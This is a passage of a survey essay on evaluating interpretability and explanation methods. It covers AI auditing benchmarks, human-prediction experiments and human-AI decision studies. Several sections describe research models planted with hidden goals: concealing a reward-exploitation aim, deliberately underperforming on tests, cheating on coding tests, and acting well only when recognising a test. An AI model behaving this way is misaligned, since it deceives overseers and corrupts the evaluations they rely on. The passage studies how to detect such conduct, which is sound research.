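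In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) judge NLAs by their performance on auditing tasks, such as detecting that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so. Performance on every task improved early in training, but longer training could reduce performance on some tasks. Developers therefore can't rely on the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training.

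### Looking for planted defects

Developers and auditors want these tools mainly to find out what is wrong with a model. To measure whether the tools help, one group of researchers can plant a defect in a model and ask another group to find it without telling them what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the aim of exploiting flaws in the system that rewards it during training, and trained it to conceal that aim. Three of four teams found it. In a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only prompt the models could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. These exercises show that auditors can find a hidden defect and that prompting isn't always enough. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

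In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could run the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. Every version also received either weaker or stronger training against confessing. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

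| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. None of the five internal tools did as well overall as the three prompting tools with a helper. The internal tools' usefulness depended on how the model had acquired the defect. When the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.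 No tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points on the most difficult models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the internal tools. The prompting tools produced no gain until a helper model used them on the agent's behalf, so the extra help accounts for much of their lead. Sheshadri and colleagues say that this support matters as much as the underlying tool. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the internal tools' output.

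In one case, internal tools helped the agent find a model's scepticism about AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs on the version that had learned from documents and had the weaker training. After seeing SAE features related to AI governance, the agent asked about specific laws and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. With activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the prompting tools it succeeded in 15, so finding the behaviour did not require looking inside the network.

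In other cases the agent had the evidence but didn't know how to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test results. The SAE had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The feature's description was accurate and closely related to the defect, but it didn't cover what the model did with those formats. By contrast, steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

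### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted defects may be unusually easy to detect by inspecting a model's internals. Extra training on a narrow subject tends to leave traces of that subject in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated. For instance, auditors could discover the word a model had learned to keep secret by looking for a concept that was active but absent from the conversation. A naturally occurring mistake usually has its cause in the prompt, so the concepts behind it don't stand out.

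*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers. It had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

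They built a prediction test from many such experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the change had shifted the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the shift was 15 points or less. Opus worked either from the conversation alone or with the help of activation oracles, an NLA or an SAE.

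None of the three tools improved Opus's predictions. This held for both target models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. The researchers also had another model search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success. Their negative result is more credible because several of them had helped develop activation oracles or NLAs.

The tools changed individual predictions, but they misled Opus about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When the change altered the behaviour, NLA descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. In the Gemma example, an auditor might learn that the model was representing parameter names and a numerical range, which she could already see from the conversation.

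Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. Opus could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The finding therefore doesn't apply to an engineer who suppresses a feature and watches what happens. Nobody knows the best possible score either, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

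Developers often defend such tools as a source of ideas to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined the four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They report that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. This weakens the defence, but there were only four cases, and people who already know the cause may write descriptions that make it easier to guess.

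### Internal evidence in system cards

A developer who has to report on a new model can't always run the experiment that would settle a question. If a model behaves well in a safety test because it has recognized the test, its good result is weak evidence of how it behaves with real users, and it may not mention the test in its written reasoning.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) to look for signs that a model knows it is being tested, reasons about how it will be graded, or has negative emotions that it doesn't express. None of these questions has a known answer to check the findings against, and the cards mostly present examples with warnings about how far to trust them.

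The warnings are justified, because when an NLA description mentions a test, the mention might be one of the false details that NLAs are known to add. Even if the model does represent the idea of being tested, this doesn't show that the idea caused its good behaviour, and the tools failed to reveal that kind of link in the prediction test. The developer would get better evidence by suppressing the representation and running the safety test again, though the experiments on circuits suggest that the result could depend on how the representation is suppressed.

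### Results now or understanding later

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specified task, because without a task nobody can say how much improvement was possible. They applied this to a simulated audit. They trained one network on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, then asked Qwen3 14B, standing in for a human auditor, to judge whether a given network had been trained on toxic comments. Showing Qwen the most important SAE feature didn't improve its accuracy, and showing it five added 4 percentage points. Yet they calculated that three features already contained nearly all the useful information, so the main limit was how well Qwen used the features. People might use them better or worse than Qwen does.

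The main reply is that understanding may be useful later, and in ways that a present-day task can't measure. Wang and colleagues compare their work on one small model to biologists' work on model organisms, where detailed knowledge of a single species proved useful well beyond that species. They also hope that knowing a mechanism will help people predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, where auditors have no test results.

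This is a reasonable case for continuing the research, but it doesn't support using the tools as evidence today. The case would be stronger if better scores on benchmarks such as MIB went along with better audits, but nobody has shown that they do. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when activation tools miss a cause, its link to the behaviour may still be present in the activations, and better tools could extract it. They also consider the possibility that the activations don't contain the link. Auditors would then need to study the network's weights or circuits, and the slow work on circuits would matter more than its practical results suggest. For now, an auditor who can run the model should start by changing the prompt and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

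## Experiments on whether people understand the model

Loan applicants and nurses usually can't rerun a model to check an explanation, as an auditor can, so what they know about the model has to come from the explanation. Researchers can find out how much they learned by testing them or by asking them.

The usual test is forward simulation, in which participants study explanations and then predict the model's output. Their score is the share of predictions that match the model's actual output, whether or not that output was correct. Language models can also make the predictions, as in the experiments on self-explanations, but the experiments in this section use people.

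Asking people whether they understand a model is easier than testing them. A researcher can have participants rate a statement such as "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. But someone who has completely misunderstood the model can still choose 5.

### Keeping the answer out of the test

A forward simulation test can easily measure whether the explanation reveals the model's answer, rather than whether people understand the model. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability. They avoided this problem by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another.

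Participants may also predict the model's outputs well because they know the subject. Suppose a doctor and a model each give the right yes-or-no diagnosis 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 81% of cases and wrong in 1%, so the doctor can predict 82% of the model's outputs by giving her own diagnosis. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that the model was wrong in half of them. On such a set, the doctor's own diagnosis would match the model's only half the time.

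In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) added another safeguard by showing one group heatmaps computed from the picture without using the model. If that group had improved as much as the others, the benefit would have come from looking at the pictures more carefully.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

Explanations are rarely perfect or worthless in practice, so it matters how much understanding a reader loses when an explanation is somewhat unfaithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Participants saw a line chart of 200 points that moved randomly up and down. The researchers had added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, somewhere in each chart. An imaginary AI put charts with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The random movements produced bumps of similar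 size, so the added shape was hard to find without help.

A heatmap marked where the added shape was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the line underneath. The researchers used no real model, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like. They varied how correct the explanation was by sliding the highlighted region sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the shape.

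The researchers recruited 200 participants online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality. They practised on 20 charts, learning after each prediction what the AI had decided, and then predicted its decisions on 20 test charts without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible throughout. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap of heatmap and true shape | Participants | Average accuracy on the test | Participants who described the right rule |
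|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, which is about three more mistakes in 20 charts. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A slightly inaccurate explanation might therefore not reduce accuracy at all, or might reduce it almost as much as a much worse one. Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ in faithfulness by about this much, so it is still unclear whether small improvements in faithfulness help anyone.

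Accuracy did not clearly fall any further between 70% and 55% overlap, which they take as a sign that explanations stop working below a threshold somewhere above 70%. The evidence for a threshold is thin, because participants at 70% overlap were already only 4.4 points above guessing and their accuracy had almost no room to fall. Accuracy fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points). A steady decline that stops when people are guessing would fit these numbers equally well.

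It is a little surprising that people did so badly at 70%, because the heatmap still covered 21 of the shape's 30 points. Someone who already knew to look for a peak or a valley could probably have found it. But participants had to discover the rule for themselves. Only four of 50 described it correctly afterwards, and the average score during practice never rose clearly above chance. This suggests that the displaced heatmaps mainly prevented people from learning the rule, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate learning a rule from applying it. It also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the displaced ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

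### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Heatmaps with 100% overlap didn't help everyone. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test charts right, which someone guessing would do about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others stayed near 50%. Participants still had to work out what to look for in the area the heatmap highlighted. When asked for the AI's rule, six people in this group described only the heatmap, not the line beneath it.

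Of the 23 good predictors, twelve described the right rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the study included the overall trend of the line and how much it varied. Some of the other eleven good predictors may have learned to recognize the right shape without being able to put it into words. Others may have found a rule of thumb that worked well enough on these charts. Baer and colleagues had only one short written answer from each person, which isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

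A high prediction score therefore doesn't show that someone can explain the model's decisions. Describing the rule was a better sign of understanding, at least with perfect heatmaps. In that condition, 12 of the 14 people who described the rule also predicted well, compared with only 8 of 17 at 85% overlap. The researchers warn that they counted even a brief mention of "peaks" as a correct description, so some of these people may have understood less than the count suggests.

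### Faithfulness scores and human prediction

Developers of explanation methods usually evaluate them with computed scores, such as those from deletion tests. Two older studies suggested that well-regarded methods often do little to help people understand models.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Students first predicted the models' outputs without explanations, then studied explanations of one of five kinds and predicted again. Some tests used forward simulation, and in the rest students predicted how the model would respond to an edited version of a case it had already classified.

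LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points when the two kinds of test were combined. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised accuracy on edited cases by 9.5 points. No other result was statistically significant, and no method clearly helped with forward simulation when that test was considered alone. The two positive results are uncertain because the paper makes 20 comparisons, and one would be expected to appear significant by chance. The sample was also small, so the study could easily have missed real benefits.

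One failure shows that the explanations lacked information about how edits would change the model's rating. The model rated a review positive when it began by calling the film "bittersweet", but negative after an edit replaced that word with "teary" and changed two other words. One method, Anchor, had given the presence of "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for the positive rating, which doesn't tell a reader what happens when the word is removed. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students got this case right in only 7 of 13 attempts.

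Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and gave them image classifiers to predict. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves mostly by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to a non-specialist. The last often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new pictures, and did this three times. They could look back at studied examples during the test, but the new pictures came without heatmaps, whereas Baer and colleagues showed a heatmap on every test chart. These are average accuracies over the three rounds:

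| What participants saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap made without the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped greatly with the huskies, where people could work out most of the rule by noticing that the model used the background. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap can show that a model relies on an animal's ears without showing whether their shape, width or colour matters. In support, they report that heatmaps helped least when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. Their explanation is sensible, but it rests on only three tasks.

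Deletion scores did not identify the helpful methods, and on the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues conclude that such scores may no longer be suitable for guiding research. Baer and colleagues report a similar result from a 2026 comparison of three heatmap methods by Kares and colleagues, in which the best method differed depending on whether it was judged by people's ratings, their performance or the computed scores.

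The older results are better evidence against using deletion scores to choose an explanation for people than for the idea that faithfulness makes no difference to understanding. Deletion scores measure faithfulness poorly, and the methods' heatmaps also differ in sharpness and detail, which could affect readers more than a modest difference in accuracy. When Baer and colleagues kept the appearance the same and changed only the position, the large errors did reduce understanding.

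### Showing people a simple model

Rudin's alternative was to use models that people can read without a separate explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people gain from such models in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the price of flats in New York with help from a model, which was a linear formula. Some saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the formula's weights, and half saw only its inputs and predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary flats, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

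People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. Seeing the eight-feature formula didn't help. In both of the first two experiments, people who saw it predicted the model's output less accurately than people who saw no weights, although the researchers had not registered a hypothesis about this comparison in advance. Few useful models are simpler than a linear formula with eight terms, but participants seem to have found it too much to work through for each flat.

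Being able to predict the model's output did not make people better at catching its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the flat had, so it greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't. For a flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly.

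The likely cause is that the weights took up people's attention. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected the mistakes better than before. In the fourth, participants saw a note that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A participant can multiply three bathrooms by $350,000 to work out what the model will predict, but she also has to stop and ask whether anyone would pay that much for the extra bathrooms. A bank that adopts a readable credit model would therefore need a way to flag unusual applicants for its loan officers.

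### Feeling that one understands

Studies that rely on ratings tend to report more positive results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of seven charts and heatmaps, including a SHAP plot of a patient's risk of death and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Each of 128 participants rated every picture with and without the text. On five-point scales, the text raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and raised trust in the model's prediction by 0.26 points.

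Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood more, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. They also report that almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. But each participant rated trust and perceived understanding only once each, and someone who liked the text could have rated both higher for that reason.

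The texts also gave people reasons to trust the model that were unrelated to how it worked. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include any known gains in accuracy, and the text about the circuit board reported that similar heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after reading this without understanding the heatmap any better.

In studies that collected both ratings and test scores, the two have matched poorly. Hase and Bansal had students rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. On the income data, explanations that combined several methods received an average rating of 5.1 out of 7, the second highest, but raised students' accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

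Many participants also said they understood the AI when Baer and colleagues had degraded its heatmaps. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, although only 8% could describe its rule and nobody predicted more than 75% of its decisions correctly.

Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were perfect, and even then weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43). The lack of correlation at 70% and 55% proves little, because nearly everyone there was close to guessing and differences between their scores were mostly luck. The result at 85% is stronger evidence, because some participants in that group predicted very well and others didn't, yet most of the ratings were still almost unrelated to accuracy.

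### Understanding the inputs

An explanation can also fail because the reader doesn't know what its terms mean. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things, and an applicant who doesn't know how the bank measured it can't dispute or improve it.

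Two questionnaires, one for numerical features and one for categorical features, cover whether people think they know what a feature means and how it was measured, and whether they can see why it would help with the prediction. The questionnaires were developed using interviews with experts, discussions with lay people and data from 1,440 participants. Before training a model, its developer gives the questionnaire to the intended readers and can then favour the features they find clear. This order matters because removing the feature "character" from the letter while leaving it in the model would make the explanation easier to read but less faithful.

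The questionnaires measure perceived understanding, so they share the weakness of other ratings. Many applicants might say that they understand "debt-to-income ratio" but be unable to calculate it. A developer could easily check this by giving a few of them some figures and asking for the ratio. Readers might also rate a feature highly because it seems sensible to consider, even if they don't know how this model uses it.

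### From lay people to professionals

Most participants in these experiments were lay people who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task. Half of those in the study by Baer and colleagues finished in just over 12 minutes. A single well-run experiment with lay people can refute a general claim, such as that a faithful explanation is enough for understanding or that people know when they have understood. But the finding that 45% of lay participants predicted a model well from perfect heatmaps is no reason to expect the same percentage among cardiologists.

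Professional knowledge could change the results in either direction. Baer and colleagues chose meaningless charts so that participants couldn't draw on experience. A cardiologist already knows which shapes in a heart trace matter, so she might recognize the relevant one even if the heatmap is slightly out of place. But she might also assume that the model uses the same signs she does. If it instead relied on the make of the recording machine, her knowledge would make the true explanation harder to accept. Professionals also use a system for months and see many of its mistakes, while Colin and colleagues gave their participants 15 pictures to learn from.

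The gap between the laboratory and real life is smaller for people who receive decisions. Most loan applicants are lay people, but they have less information about the AI than the participants did. Baer and colleagues gave every participant 20 practice rounds and revealed the AI's decision after each one, whereas a refused applicant typically gets one letter about one decision.

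## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer who can predict a model's output may still follow its advice when that advice is wrong, so tests of understanding can't show whether an explanation is useful. To measure usefulness directly, Guo and colleagues specify a decision, the unknown fact that determines which choice is right, and a score for each combination of choice and fact. They define an explanation's value as how much it raises the average score.

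### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Suppose the loan officer has the applicant's file and the model's recommendation, and the bank's software adds a SHAP chart. The software calculates the chart from the file and the recommendation, so the chart contains no new facts about the applicant. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner would get the same average score with or without the chart. This reasoner knows how often each combination of file, recommendation, chart and outcome occurs, and always makes the choice with the highest expected score. If the file includes all of the model's inputs, the recommendation doesn't raise the ideal reasoner's average score either.

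Any benefit from an explanation must therefore come from compensating for human limits. One loan officer might overlook evidence in a long file, and a chart could make it easier to find. Another might know the evidence but weigh it carelessly. An explanation could help her judge whether the recommendation is right, for instance if it stresses the factors she considers important. But someone who knows nothing about lending or the model's record has nothing to compare an explanation with, so it can help her only if it includes direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the recommendation is correct.

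Real loan officers also know far less about the model than the ideal reasoner does. An officer could learn from a chart that a new model relies on applicants' email providers, which she couldn't learn from the file. So explanations can still help, but the proof does mean that researchers who expect one to help should be able to name the human limit it compensates for.

### Three measures of value

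Guo and colleagues illustrate their approach with a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. A doctor who knew nothing about individual patients could score 0.5 by never ordering a biopsy. A doctor who knew each patient's risk would order one whenever the chance of disease was above 50%.

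This invented example shows how the three measures differ. Suppose 40% of patients have an 80% chance of disease and the rest have a 20% chance. An ideal reasoner with the patients' data orders biopsies only for the high-risk group and scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. Doctors working without an explanation find half of the high-risk patients and score 0.56. With an explanation, they find three quarters and score 0.59.

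| Measure | What it compares | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Ideal use of the data, against the best score with no data | 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 |
| Human-complementary value | Ideal use of the data, against the best score an ideal reasoner could get from the doctors' unaided decisions | 0.62 − 0.56 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural value | Doctors with the explanation, against doctors without it | 0.59 − 0.56 = 0.03 |

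The theoretic value depends only on the decision and the data, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is close to zero, even perfect use of the data would barely improve decisions, and a researcher should choose another task. The human-complementary value is the part of the theoretic value that people miss on their own. To measure the behavioural value, researchers have to give explanations to some people and not to others.

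Guo and colleagues used real hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without data. They then asked how much of this an ideal reasoner could get from an explanation alone, without the X-ray. Showing the most similar patient was more informative than LIME or SHAP, but every explanation they tried fell far short of 0.12. A doctor would therefore still need to get most of the information from the X-ray, perhaps using the explanation as a guide.

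The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, but no doctors took part, so this doesn't show that doctors' own judgement captures almost nothing. Guo and colleagues generated the "human" decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, and they used blood tests for heart problems to decide who had the disease. They also picked the score of 0.5 for demonstration. The example illustrates the method well, but it is not evidence about how much explanations could help doctors.

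### Two experiments with different results

Guo and colleagues also applied their measures to two earlier experiments with real participants. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left much room for explanations to help. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with a heatmap of important words and by 8 points with two similar reviews as examples.

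However, a heatmap that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points. The 95% confidence intervals for the real and random heatmaps overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10), so most of the benefit may not have depended on which words the model used. Highlighting might have made people read more carefully, or trust the AI more and follow it more often. Guo and colleagues count all three explanations as successes, which is fair if the only question is whether accuracy rose. For a developer deciding whether faithful explanations are worth the effort, the 3-point difference between the real and random heatmaps matters more.

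The second experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), asked people to judge whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The comparison group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Other participants also saw an explanation, which supported the AI's preferred answer, supported both answers, switched between these two formats, or came from an expert. No type of explanation changed average accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. The clearest effect was on the beer reviews, where explanations that supported both answers lowered accuracy by 2 points.

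Guo and colleagues calculated that these explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what was already in people's own judgements. They argue that a pilot study without explanations would have shown this in advance. Running such a pilot is sensible because it is cheap, but they made the calculation after the results were known. Two experiments are also too few to establish that the human-complementary value predicts where explanations will help.

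### Pooling the experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes, meaning separate measured comparisons, from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe it as an analysis of 370 studies. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

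Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For example, if people with AI average 75 points, people alone average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.5.

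Explanations made no significant difference to either result, although nearly half of the effect sizes came from conditions that included them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on other factors, such as how to divide a task between people and AI.

That recommendation goes further than the evidence supports. The analysis compared experiments with and without explanations, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. This comparison is a much weaker test than randomly assigning explanations within one experiment. An average near zero could also result from benefits in some settings and harm in others, and the results varied greatly between experiments.

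Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such a pattern in the same 74 papers. They proposed that people need to find out whether their decisions were right before they can learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback. In a typical experiment, participants did about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback.

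| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | *g* against the better of person or AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. The evidence for harm without feedback is fairly strong, but the evidence for a benefit with feedback is weak, because the interval includes zero and the 24 effect sizes come from at most ten papers. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a correlation. None of the experiments varied feedback itself, so those that provided it may also have had easier tasks or better explanations.

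Even if they are right, many workplaces can't provide the accurate, timely feedback that Berger and colleagues say is necessary. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Unread explanations

An explanation can't improve a decision if the person deciding doesn't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare ways of presenting explanations. They assumed that participants would read the explanations, but found that some did not.

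Participants saw data on 15 Portuguese university students, such as grades, credits and debts. They predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out, once before and once after seeing the AI's suggestion. Some got no explanation, while others saw which facts had most influenced the suggestion, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. The researchers set the AI to be right in 11 of the 15 cases and analysed the results of 283 people.

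In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. For one student, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those tested didn't follow it. The researchers admit they hid it too well. The instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and a few people may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The 87% is therefore probably higher than the share of people who ignore explanations in general.

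Skipping an explanation can be reasonable, because reading it takes time and often doesn't change the decision. Participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion, and the AI was right about 73% of the time. If the participants' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where they agreed and 41% of the cases where they disagreed. Checking is therefore more useful after a disagreement, and participants did take about twice as long then. But people who check only when they disagree with the AI will miss the cases where both make the same mistake, which would be about 9% of all cases under the same assumption.

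Slower decisions were not more accurate. Final choices that took under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Hard cases probably take longer, so this doesn't show that reading explanations makes decisions worse. Still, researchers can't use reading time as a substitute for measuring whether an explanation helped.

### Persuasion without discrimination

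Explanations that people do read can lead to overreliance, which means following a model's advice when the advice is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is correct. A useful explanation should make people follow correct advice more often without making them follow wrong advice more often.

When the AI in the student experiment disagreed with a participant's first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they still often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

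Text explanations seem to have persuaded participants with no experience of AI without helping them judge the advice. These participants switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. Participants with experience of AI who read the same kind of text switched 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues present these subgroup figures as descriptive and did not test them formally.

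Another weakness of their comparison between formats is that the groups used different AI systems, which may partly explain any differences. The groups with highlights or no explanation took part in a first round, in which the researchers had scripted the AI's suggestions and then created highlights to match. The groups with texts and bar charts took part in a second round with a real model.

One way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared simple explanations with three such "cognitive forcing" designs, one of which required people to make their own decision first. According to Spillner and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked them less. A bank that let its staff choose the design they preferred might therefore end up with the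 less effective one.

Making people decide first may also cause underreliance. In the student experiment, the longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to abandon it when the AI disagreed. They may have become attached to an answer they had put effort into, or they may have had good reasons for it.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations are most clearly useful when they let the reader verify the advice quickly. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, with the explanation that the applicant claims a monthly income of $4,000 on page 3 of her file, but her payslip on page 17 shows $2,400. The loan officer can confirm the discrepancy in seconds without trusting the model. The officer can also use this information whether or not the model relied on it, as with the self-explanations that Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to treat as arguments.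 A SHAP chart that gives income a weight of 0.2 may be just as quick to read, but it leaves the officer no surer whether the applicant would repay.

In fact-checking, people can often compare a model's verdict with the documents behind it. Sun treats this source evidence and the model's written explanation as separate aids to validating a verdict. The explanation describes how the model reached its verdict, while the source evidence can show whether the claim is true. Sun also notes that highlighting separate words may not show how a claim relates to its evidence. For example, if the claim and the evidence both mention someone called Rodney, the reader needs to see that the two mentions correspond. An explanation that links the matching passages gives the reader something specific to check.

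Fok and Weld (2024) argued that explanations help decisions only if they let people verify the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree, because an explanation can be informative just by tending to look different when the model is wrong. For example, a doctor can't verify a diagnosis from the highlighted commas in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation heatmap, but a doctor who knows that they appear when the model is wrong can treat them as a warning.

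Guo and colleagues are right about the logic, but the doctor has to learn the pattern somehow. She could learn it from feedback on many cases, or someone who has already studied the model could tell her. Participants in the student experiment had neither, since the researchers deliberately didn't tell them whether their answers were right. If the same was true in most of the experiments Berger and colleagues examined, it would help explain why explanations without feedback were associated with poor results. Verification is therefore especially valuable where feedback is slow or missing, as in lending.

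### Experiments without the AI alone

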